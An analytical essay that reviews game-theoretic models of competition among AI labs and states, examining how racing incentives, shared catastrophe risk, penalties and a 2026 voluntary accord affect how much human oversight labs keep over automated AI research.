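Better automated safeguards can make disaster more likely in this model. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.25, for example, the leader can at first keep full human oversight, because a runner-up that overtook would get at most 0.7, compared with 0.75 for letting the leader win. Now suppose AI reviewers improve until research with no human oversight succeeds half the time, while full oversight still guarantees success. Overtaking is then worth almost 0.85, which gives the runner-up a reason to cut oversight. The leader ends up keeping only 30% of full oversight, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 35%.

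At maximum enmity, the same safeguards help because the leader keeps 30% with or without them. They reduce the chance of disaster from 70% to 35%. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding whether to deploy technologies before they know how to make them safe, has a similar result. When competitors hold back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt them to take more risk, which may cancel or even reverse the improvement.

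### When the faster lab can still lose

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a slower lab sometimes finds the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore treat the score as something that only improves a team's odds. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × score advantage))

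The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. When m is 6, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a lab a 65% chance of winning, and an advantage of 0.5 gives it a 95% chance. As m grows without limit, the higher-scoring lab's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck makes a team more careful, because cutting safety does less to improve its chances of winning. In the original model, two equally capable teams that know they are equal keep no safety. With luck included, the payoffs imply that each keeps safety of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. At maximum enmity, safety is 10% when m is 20, 33% when m is 6, and 100% when m is 2 or less.

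Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that luck also changes how information about rivals' capabilities affects safety. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, it is safer for states to see each other's capabilities when m is below about 6, but more dangerous when m is above that. When luck plays a large part, close rivals have less reason to cut safety deeply, while states that can see they are far behind still give up the race.

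Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of hidden capabilities with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They think credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented this rush. I wouldn't put much weight on the example as evidence, because many models can be matched to some historical case, but it does show that a country can race to catch up with a rival that isn't ahead.

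Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. If Anthropic is right that most AI progress is incremental, the original model may be a reasonable approximation, and close rivals have a lot to gain from small cuts in oversight.

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's count too, which fits automated research well because a lab's agents can do serious harm while the lab is in second place. This change makes both sides less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. With maximum enmity and no information about capability, safety can fall by half if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state less concerned about disaster cuts safety more, and that its more careful rival then cuts safety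 in response. By analogy, one company that takes the danger lightly could lead its competitors to reduce human oversight too.

### One choice at a constant price

When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in a journal in 2016, they added the condition that its results should hold in more realistic models, but some of the results do not.

A smaller lead does not always reduce safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the competitors are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close behind, the laggard gambles on risky technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A tie is safer than a narrow lead in this model, although it is the most dangerous situation in the original one.

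The choice between levels of safety also matters. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about two states, allow only a complete pause or a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formulas give three outcomes for an evenly matched, winner-takes-all race with little luck:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what winning is worth, both states race.
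- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it costs more than that, each pauses whatever the other does.

The more important change Roussel and colleagues make to the 2013 model is that labs must either pause or race, so a leader can't trim its precautions just enough to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and a catastrophe whose harm is twice the value of winning, the leader pauses, the laggard races, and the laggard wins about 38% of the time. In the 2013 model with full information, the leader always wins. Roussel and colleagues also present the possibility of a catastrophe whose harm exceeds the value of winning as a departure, but a low value of e has the same effect in the 2013 model.

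Human oversight seems closer to the original model in this respect, since a company can choose to review 40% of its experiments rather than all or none. But a few decisions, such as whether a person must approve a large training run, are more like a choice between pausing and racing.

All the teams in the original model choose once, at the same time, so the series of small cuts only illustrates how they might reach the equilibrium. No team can restore its reviewers after seeing a rival do so, or threaten to cut its own oversight if a rival cuts first. Because the model leaves out all restraint that depends on a later response, it is probably too pessimistic about companies that can observe each other and change course, at least while their cuts remain reversible.

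The model may also be too pessimistic because each unit of safety in it slows a team by the same amount. Suppose instead that safety of s lowers a team's score by s², so that the first precautions slow it only slightly and the last ones slow it much more. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.25 then allows safety of 50% rather than 25%. Human oversight probably follows this pattern to some extent, because a researcher who spots a dead end early adds little delay or even saves time, while having a person read every transcript takes a great deal of time. A leader under pressure would give up reading transcripts first. Whether it could do so safely depends on how much of the protection came from that reading, which the model can't represent because every unit of safety in it prevents the same amount of harm.

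## What the number of labs, the prize and the shared danger each contribute

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chance decides how capable each team is, and a new team takes nothing away from the others. Real AI labs compete for the same researchers, chips and investors, so a new lab can leave the existing ones with less. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which delays the firm but makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

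### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same total industry resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. This makes development faster and catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

A simple example, which is not their model, illustrates one way this can happen. Suppose n labs of equal size each divide their resources between speed and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its spending on speed divided by all the labs' spending on speed. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to the share of its resources that it spends on safety, and a lab gets nothing unless it both wins and succeeds. In equilibrium, each lab then chooses

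share spent on speed = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

The share each lab spends on speed is 33% with two labs, 40% with three and 44% with five, and the chance of disaster is the same percentage. With two labs, each lab accounts for half of the total spending on speed, so spending 1% more raises its chance of winning by about 0.5%. With five labs, the same increase raises its chance by about 0.8%. The increase reduces safety by the same amount in both cases, so labs spend more on speed when there are more of them.

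When the model is applied to human oversight, the pool of resources includes the working hours of experienced researchers, who can spend their time getting more out of their agents or checking what the agents did. If some of them leave a large lab to found a rival, the industry has as many potential reviewers as before, but they may spend fewer hours reviewing. The model fits oversight poorly when researchers do both at once, as when a researcher checking an agent's work spots a dead end.

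Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer of them than this, but if there are more, they expect to lose from it and race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

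Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a lab, that it loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and that any lab's AGI has a 15% chance of causing one. Even the winner then has an expected loss of 65. If one of five equal labs drops out and the others continue, its expected loss is 150. If it stays in, its one-in-five chance of winning reduces that loss to 133. Every lab would prefer that nobody built AGI, but no lab gains by leaving. A lab could reason the same way about research with little human oversight, and do it despite thinking that nobody should.

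The Harris School suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because shared constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This account of their motives is plausible but hard to test, because an executive who believed his own lab was the most careful might behave the same way.

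In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger when there are many firms and increase it when there are few. According to the Harris School, a government-sponsored project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more careful.

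Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, had earlier reached a similarly mixed answer about the price of computing power. Labs in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Three parameters matter:

- α (alpha) is how quickly safety improves with computing power.
- β (beta) is how quickly performance improves with computing power.
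- θ (theta) is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

If the labs are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a safe outcome more likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If θ is 2, a lab that doubles its spending on both performance and safety multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 0.7, because the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety lowers it. Cheaper computing power is therefore dangerous in this case. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.2.

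Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to a single lab can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase that chance. They tested these claims numerically at many settings but did not prove them. Their model assumes that all safety comes from computing power, which fits automated reviewers better than human ones. Cheaper computing power lets a lab run more experiments, but it doesn't provide more people to read the results.

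### When a lab accepts another month of delay

A lab has two reasons to go faster than the labs would jointly choose. It wants to win, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much each reason contributes to the extra speed.

Gan's model covers a takeoff period that begins with an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Equally capable labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. Because each lab's computing power doubles every six months, halving the capability research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

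The danger is a *hazard*, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and part from training a more capable one. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both parts. A year of learning cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

This model has no human reviewers. The closest stand-in for how much oversight a lab keeps is the time it spends at each level of capability, since a lab that waits for people reaches each level later. But a lab in the model slows down by giving research less computing power, not by making agents wait for approval, and its safety knowledge grows whether or not anyone reads the results.

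A lab's payoff is the product of three factors:

payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving late × (B + Π × chance of winning)

Every lab keeps a payoff B if there is no catastrophe, and Π is the extra prize for commercial leadership. The discount rate r is small, at 0.25% a month. The danger is shared because a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's payoff.

Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on speed. Gan sets κ at 0.075. At that value, three level labs each win 33% of the time. A lab six months ahead of two level rivals wins 44% of the time, and a lab a year ahead wins 55%.

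A lab decides how fast to go by comparing these gains from speed with V, which Gan calls the value of a month. V is how much cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the takeoff period) falls if all the labs take one more month. A V of 8% means cumulative hazard falls by 0.08. A cumulative hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%.

Suppose that one of N equal labs considers taking another month:

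1. Its own research causes 1/N of the hazard, so the month reduces cumulative hazard by V/N.
2. It loses r because its payoff arrives later.
3. It loses κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance of the prize falls. Here π (small pi) is Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

The lab accepts the month if the benefit in the first step is at least as large as the two costs. Multiplying by N gives

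V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs take the extra month together. Nobody's chance of the prize changes, and the labs count the whole reduction in hazard, so they accept the month if

V ≥ r

Gan's main case has three labs and a prize worth half the total stake (π = 0.5). Racing labs need V to be at least 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, V only needs to be at least 0.25%. Racing labs therefore require 33 times as much safety in return for a month of their time.

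At the racing speed, V is 8.3%. If all three labs took another month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. If one lab did so alone, the risk would fall by only about 0.7 percentage points, and that lab would be less likely to win the prize.

The benefit of an extra month also depends on what the labs learn during it. By Gan's figures, another month at the racing speed reduces cumulative hazard by 10.8% through extra safety knowledge but adds 2.6% because the labs are exposed to dangerous models for longer. If a month of waiting for human approval taught the labs less than about a quarter of what the model assumes, the wait would make a catastrophe more likely. In this model, a reviewer who approves everything could be worse than having no reviewer, because the review takes time and produces no knowledge.

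### Two, three and four labs

Gan models a scenario with an 18-month takeoff period, a 75% chance of catastrophe and three companies. These numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's set of proposals for slowing AI development in the United States. Gan also set the racing speed himself, by assuming that three competing labs put 50% of their computing power into research and choosing the value of κ that made them do so. The model therefore predicts how the labs' behaviour changes in other conditions, but not how fast three labs race.

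| Case | V needed to accept another month | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% (imposed) | 18 months | 75% (input) |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

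V falls as labs slow down, because they have already learned much of what makes later models safer. Labs slow down until V reaches the level in the second column, so a higher level means faster research. An extra lab raises this level because each lab then counts a smaller fraction of the danger it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from.

Under the common rule, labs use only 0.06% of their computing power for research, which is close to stopping. They still finish in 69 months only because their computing power keeps doubling. By the end, 0.06% is more than three times the computing power a racing lab used for research at the start. Labs under such a strict limit would probably buy fewer chips. The model also leaves out revenue from customers and the benefits of earlier medical or scientific progress, so labs have little reason to hurry except discounting. Gan also works out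 a milder rule that can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year. Under that rule, labs use 7.7% of their computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

The effect of a fourth lab depends on whether it adds to the industry's total hazard at a given speed. In the table, that total is the same for any number of labs, so each of four labs is less dangerous than each of three. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect of competition. When he instead gives each lab a fixed hazard of its own, the V that labs need is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three labs, each lab races a little less hard, because its chance of the prize is smaller and what it keeps without winning matters more. The total danger still rises in all of Gan's calibrated cases, which go up to five labs, because there are more labs that can cause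 a catastrophe.

A fixed hazard per lab seems to better describe research with little human oversight. A fourth lab that lets its agents run without review adds another place for something to go wrong and doesn't make the other three labs' agents safer. If this description is right, the number of labs matters more because any one of them can fail than because having more labs forces each to cut oversight.

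Where a new lab gets its resources also matters. Each lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power, while the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result divide a fixed pool. A lab that raises new money could therefore affect the race differently from one that takes staff and chips from its rivals.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Gan separates the two reasons for racing by removing each in turn. To remove the contest, he awards the prize by lottery, so speed no longer affects who wins it. To remove the effect of sharing the danger, he makes each lab count all the hazard its own research adds, instead of a third. The table gives the V that labs need and the chance of catastrophe for each combination.

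| | Each lab counts a third of the hazard it adds | Each lab counts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Prize depends on speed | 8.3%, catastrophe 75% | 2.75%, catastrophe 33% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.75%, catastrophe 12% | 0.25%, catastrophe 6% |

Removing both the contest and the shared danger gives the same result as a common rule and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, it accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If he removes the shared danger first, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

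The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard needs V to be three times as high to justify any given private cost of delay, and the contest makes that cost 11 times as large. Multiplied together, these factors give the 33-fold gap between a racing lab and a common rule. The factors are the same in either order, so they are probably a better summary than the percentages. By this measure, the prize matters more than the shared danger in Gan's main case, although the 11 depends on the racing speed he imposed.

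The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing labs need V to be 1.7%, which is 6.9 times the level under a common rule. The shared danger still contributes a factor of three, so the contest contributes a factor of only about 2.3. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 44% of the reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

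If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, labs in the model would go at least as fast as the imposed racing speed even without a contest, because each counts only a third of a fairly small danger. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%, though the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. Companies with similar views might drop slow human review even if they had nothing to win by being first.

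The two forces also have different remedies. A windfall clause, which shares the prize, makes winning less valuable. Legal liability makes a company bear more of the damage it causes. In Gan's main case, weakening the contest helps more than making each lab bear the danger it creates, but the reverse could be true for labs that see little danger.

### One careful lab

A company that wants to keep human oversight may have to do so without a common rule. Gan calculates what happens if one of three labs slows down and the other two respond as they like. The last column follows from his formula for the contest.

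| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one careful lab | Catastrophe, common rule at the same share | Careful lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

Restraint by one lab achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same restraint would achieve if it applied to all three labs. Most of this benefit comes from the lab's own research becoming less dangerous. If a lab slowed to 0.06% and its rivals did not react, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%. Because the rivals slow down too, it falls further, to 57%.

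In this model, a lab that keeps its reviewers makes its own agents safer whatever its rivals do, so the common argument that restraint is pointless because rivals will carry on is too strong. But even at 10%, restraint makes the lab arrive almost 10 months after its rivals and cuts its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 19%.

In the Harris School's account of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors should also slow down if one company convincingly commits to more safety, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With one lab out of contention, each remaining lab is more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But the race between the two remaining labs is also closer, and a small head start more often affects who wins. By Gan's formulas, the first effect is stronger and the rivals slow down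 if the prize is worth more than B, the amount every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe. If the prize is worth less, the rivals speed up.

A pledge by the labs to slow down would not last in Gan's model. If all three slowed to 0.06%, V would be 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that a racing lab needs, so each would gain by speeding up again, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The labs choose their speed only once, so rivals cannot respond if one of them breaks the pledge.

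### What labs do with extra safety

Regulators could require more safety work without limiting speed. Gan models this by raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, which makes safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast. Racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but it is 4% under a common rule with the same safety share.

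Labs speed up because extra safety makes each month of delay less valuable. For example, when safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their old speed. But they raise their research share to 61%, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the improvement, and up to a third in Gan's other cases with more productive safety research.

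The offset is only partial, so the requirement still helps. In the 2013 model, by contrast, better automated safeguards could make a disaster more likely if they led a runner-up to try to overtake the leader. Gan may overstate the offset for a 25% safety share, because the labs in his model make room for research by using all the computing power that would otherwise serve customers, and real companies need the income from those customers.

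The same thing could happen with human oversight. If better tools help reviewers learn more from each experiment, a company may decide that it needs fewer weeks of review. It would still be safer than before, but by less than if it had kept the original review period. A rule that set a minimum period of human review before each large training run would prevent companies from trading the improvement for speed.

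### Publishing every finding at once

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows labs to the pace of a common rule, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All labs then work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead. Each lab's research brings the whole industry's arrival forward and raises the whole industry's hazard in the same proportion. A lab therefore weighs the full danger against the full gain in time, as it would under a common rule, and research falls to an average of 0.06% of computing power.

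This would be a surprising way to protect human oversight, because a lab would gain nothing by dropping its reviewers, so no one would need to check that it kept them. The 2013 result on information doesn't contradict this, because the teams in that model learn how capable their rivals are but not how to match them.

These conditions are hard to meet, however. If a lab published its findings six months late, its head start would multiply its odds against each rival by about 1.6, and some of the competition would return. Keeping research private would have the same effect. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without sharing their own. The model counts only the hazard from the labs' own research, so it omits the danger that published findings could help outsiders build dangerous systems with no human oversight.

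### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers:

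- Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees the repairs.

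The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that turning the four layers into law over time may make sense. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race. It sets no penalties and does not limit how fast labs develop, so each lab in his model still needs a V of 8.3% before it accepts another month of delay. Audits could lead labs to do more safety work, but the labs would offset part of this by speeding up. Even a law that required all four layers would leave each lab free to choose its speed. The case with a 25% safety share roughly indicates how much such an agreement could achieve in the model, but it doesn't estimate the accord's effects, since the accord sets no safety share.

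Gan acknowledges that his model does not measure how well monitoring and audits work, so they may do more than his result suggests. If an auditor found failing controls at a lab and the lab stopped a training run to fix them, the accord would slow that lab down in practice. The meetings on standards could also lead towards a common rule, although Gan notes that they may raise antitrust concerns.

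The accord provides for some human oversight, because the board committee must receive reports and make sure the company deals with problems. But this is oversight of the company's controls, not human direction of its research. None of the four layers requires a person to choose research questions, read the results of an experiment or approve a large training run. A company could satisfy all four while its agents planned and ran nearly all of its research, as long as its controls worked and the auditors could confirm it.

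## Who bears the loss when unsupervised research goes wrong

In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys every lab's payoff, but each lab still races, partly because it counts only the danger its own research adds. Other losses from weak oversight fall on one lab alone.

In this example, two equally capable labs compete for a prize worth 1. If both keep human oversight, or both cut it, each wins half the time. If only one cuts it, that lab wins 80% of the time. A cut by either lab or both causes a catastrophe with probability p, which leaves both labs with nothing. The example assumes that there is no catastrophe if both labs keep full oversight.

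If the rival keeps its oversight, a lab that does the same gets 0.5 on average. A lab that cuts oversight gets 0.8(1 − p), which is higher only if p is below 0.375.

Suppose the rival has already cut oversight. The chance of catastrophe is then p whether or not the lab cuts too, so the lab's expected value is 0.5(1 − p) if it cuts and 0.2(1 − p) if it doesn't. Cutting is two and a half times as good, even if p is 0.99.

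### When danger makes restraint possible

| Danger (p) | Rival keeps oversight: keep / cut | Rival has cut: keep / cut | Confidence in the rival needed to keep oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 / 0.72 | 0.18 / 0.45 | None is enough |
| 40% | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.12 / 0.30 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.25 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.125 | 20% |

If p is below 0.375, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both cut oversight, and each ends up with 0.5(1 − p) instead of the 0.5 it would get if both kept it. Above 0.375, they are in a coordination game and may both keep oversight or both cut it. A lab gains by keeping oversight only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above 0.6(1 − p)/p, which is shown in the last column.

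Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, starts from one in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. A 2026 essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues that this is wrong if the danger is high enough. Its players either build superintelligent AI or pause, and a joint pause is worth nothing to either. They are in a coordination game if

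p > W / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is the cost of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, p has to be above only 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The essay points out that the heads of Anthropic and xAI have both put the danger at 10% or more.

The danger needed to deter a lab from cutting human oversight can be lower still. If each lab in the example loses nine times the prize in a catastrophe, a lab gains by cutting oversight first only if p is below 0.3/(0.8 + 9), or about 3%. If both labs keep their reviewers, either can still win the prize, so they give up less than if both stopped building AI.

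Others have reached similar conclusions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, and *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that restraint is possible. In the example, it is an equilibrium for both labs to cut oversight at every level of danger. The labs may also disagree about the danger. A lab that puts p at 10% will cut oversight regardless of what its rival does. If the rival expects this, it will cut oversight too, even if it puts p at 50%.

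Labs therefore need some assurance about each other. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) quotes a revised Anthropic policy under which the company will delay development only while it believes it has a significant lead. Joint testing and shared information could give labs more confidence in each other, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter them from collaborating.

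### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when competitors act. The paper, first posted in December 2025, treats the release of AGI as a real option, meaning an investment that a player can make now or later. An ordinary investor who fears an expensive mistake usually waits, but Tan studies what happens when a rival may go first.

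Two players can each pay a cost I to deploy an AGI worth A, and A moves up and down at random over time. The AGI is safe with probability q, which rises with the time spent on safety research before deployment. If it is unsafe, it causes a ruin that costs each player D. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other player, the follower, gets a share S of the AGI's value:

leader's payoff = (1 − S)qA − (1 − q)D − I

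follower's payoff = SqA − (1 − q)D

A player races if it would rather lead than follow. The expected cost of ruin is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the player races when

A > I / ((1 − 2S)q)

However, the leader expects to gain from deploying only when its own payoff is above zero:

A > (I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − S)q)

Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*. Players in this range race even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the table's example, deployment costs 10, the AGI is 80% likely to be safe, and the follower gets nothing.

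| What happens at this value of the AGI | Ruin costs each player 100 | Ruin costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Players start racing | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader breaks even | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| The two players together break even | 62.5 | 512.5 |

If the AGI is worth 25 and ruin is a loss of 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model are in a similar position when there are too many of them.

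Tan emphasises that the suicide region grows as the harm from ruin increases. It grows because the players expect to lose in more of the situations where they race. They don't race in more situations, since they start racing at 12.5 in both columns.

Deploying the AGI in Tan's model would correspond to letting agents run the research without waiting for people, and time spent on safety research to time spent on human review. The fit is loose because Tan's players deploy once and can't undo it, while a lab can cut its oversight gradually and may be able to restore some of it. In Tan's model, as in Gan's, safety also increases with time whether or not a person has reviewed anything.

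### What makes the danger cancel

Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, where the prospect of greater losses from war discourages a first strike. A country that holds back in a nuclear standoff survives, so it is choosing between war and peace. The model reaches the opposite result for the AGI race because it assumes that if one developer holds back, its rival will deploy anyway, which leaves the developer facing the same risk of ruin either way.

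*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, assumes that players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival is accelerating by default. By Tan's account, the paper finds that restraint can last if the loss from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

A lab deciding about oversight is often between these positions, because it can't see exactly how much oversight its rival keeps. If p is 10% and each lab's loss from a catastrophe is nine times the prize, a lab in the two-lab example gains by keeping oversight when it thinks there is at least a 28% chance that its rival will too. The danger cancels out of the decision completely only if the lab is certain that its rival has cut oversight.

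The model also omits the safety a player would gain by waiting, because it compares leading and following at the same moment. Tan leaves it to later research to work out the value of the option to wait, and notes that the random movement of A does not affect the thresholds. If a lab expected another month of review to make its research much safer, and expected its rival to take at least that long, it would have a reason to wait that these formulas leave out.

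The cancellation doesn't require the winner to take everything, since D drops out of the racing threshold for any S below one half. But sharing the prize makes players start racing later. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, works out when the suicide region exists:

D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − q))

If the winner takes everything, any possibility of ruin creates a suicide region. In the example above, the region disappears if ruin means a loss of 100 and the follower gets at least 40% of the AGI's value. If the loss is 1,000, the follower must get almost 49% for the region to disappear.

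When the model is applied to oversight, its most doubtful assumption is that a second careless lab adds no danger, because two labs with unsupervised agents can fail separately. Suppose each careless lab in the two-lab example has its own chance p of causing a catastrophe. If its rival has cut oversight, a lab's expected payoff is 0.5(1 − p)² of the prize if it cuts oversight too and 0.2(1 − p) if it doesn't, so it keeps oversight if p is above 60%. That threshold falls to about 3.2% if the lab would lose nine times the value of the prize in a catastrophe.

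The 3.2% threshold is very close to the 3.1% at which a lab no longer gains by cutting oversight first. Between these figures, a lab's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, but above 3.2% each lab keeps oversight whatever its rival does. A very large shared loss can therefore protect oversight even after a rival has cut it, provided the lab believes its own agents would add to the danger.

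### Why smaller disasters may not help

Tan doubts that a limited disaster, or *warning shot*, would persuade competitors to slow down, as some people hope it would. Tan's reason is that such an event would raise the players' estimate of D, and D doesn't affect when they start racing.

A warning shot could even speed developers up. Many believe they are more careful than their rivals, which gives them an extra reason to go first. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%. If it counts ruin as a loss of 100, it starts racing when the AGI is worth 6.25, compared with 12.5 if it thought both were equally safe. If a warning shot convinces it that ruin would be a loss of 200, it races even for an AGI worth almost nothing.

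Tan allows one exception, for a disaster severe enough that governments change the payoffs. The two-lab example suggests another. If a warning shot raised both labs' estimate of p from 20% to 50% while they still had their reviewers, it would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If both had already cut their reviewers, neither would gain by restoring oversight alone, so a warning shot is more useful if it comes early.

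### How large a penalty would have to be

A penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel, because it isn't part of the follower's payoff. Tan finds that a winner-takes-all race needs a penalty of 2D, which makes the leader bear the ruin of both players. With D at 100, a penalty of 200 raises the value at which players start racing from 12.5 to 62.5, where the two together break even. Tan describes 2D as the amount that eliminates the suicide region, but by the paper's definition of that region, a penalty of D is enough, because it raises the racing threshold to 37.5, where the leader breaks even before paying the penalty.

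Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral. But these figures are for a case where the leader pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. Under the actual proposal, a developer would deposit money in advance and lose it for deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong. A penalty of 40 that the leader is certain to pay deters it as much as a penalty of 200 that it expects to pay one time in five.

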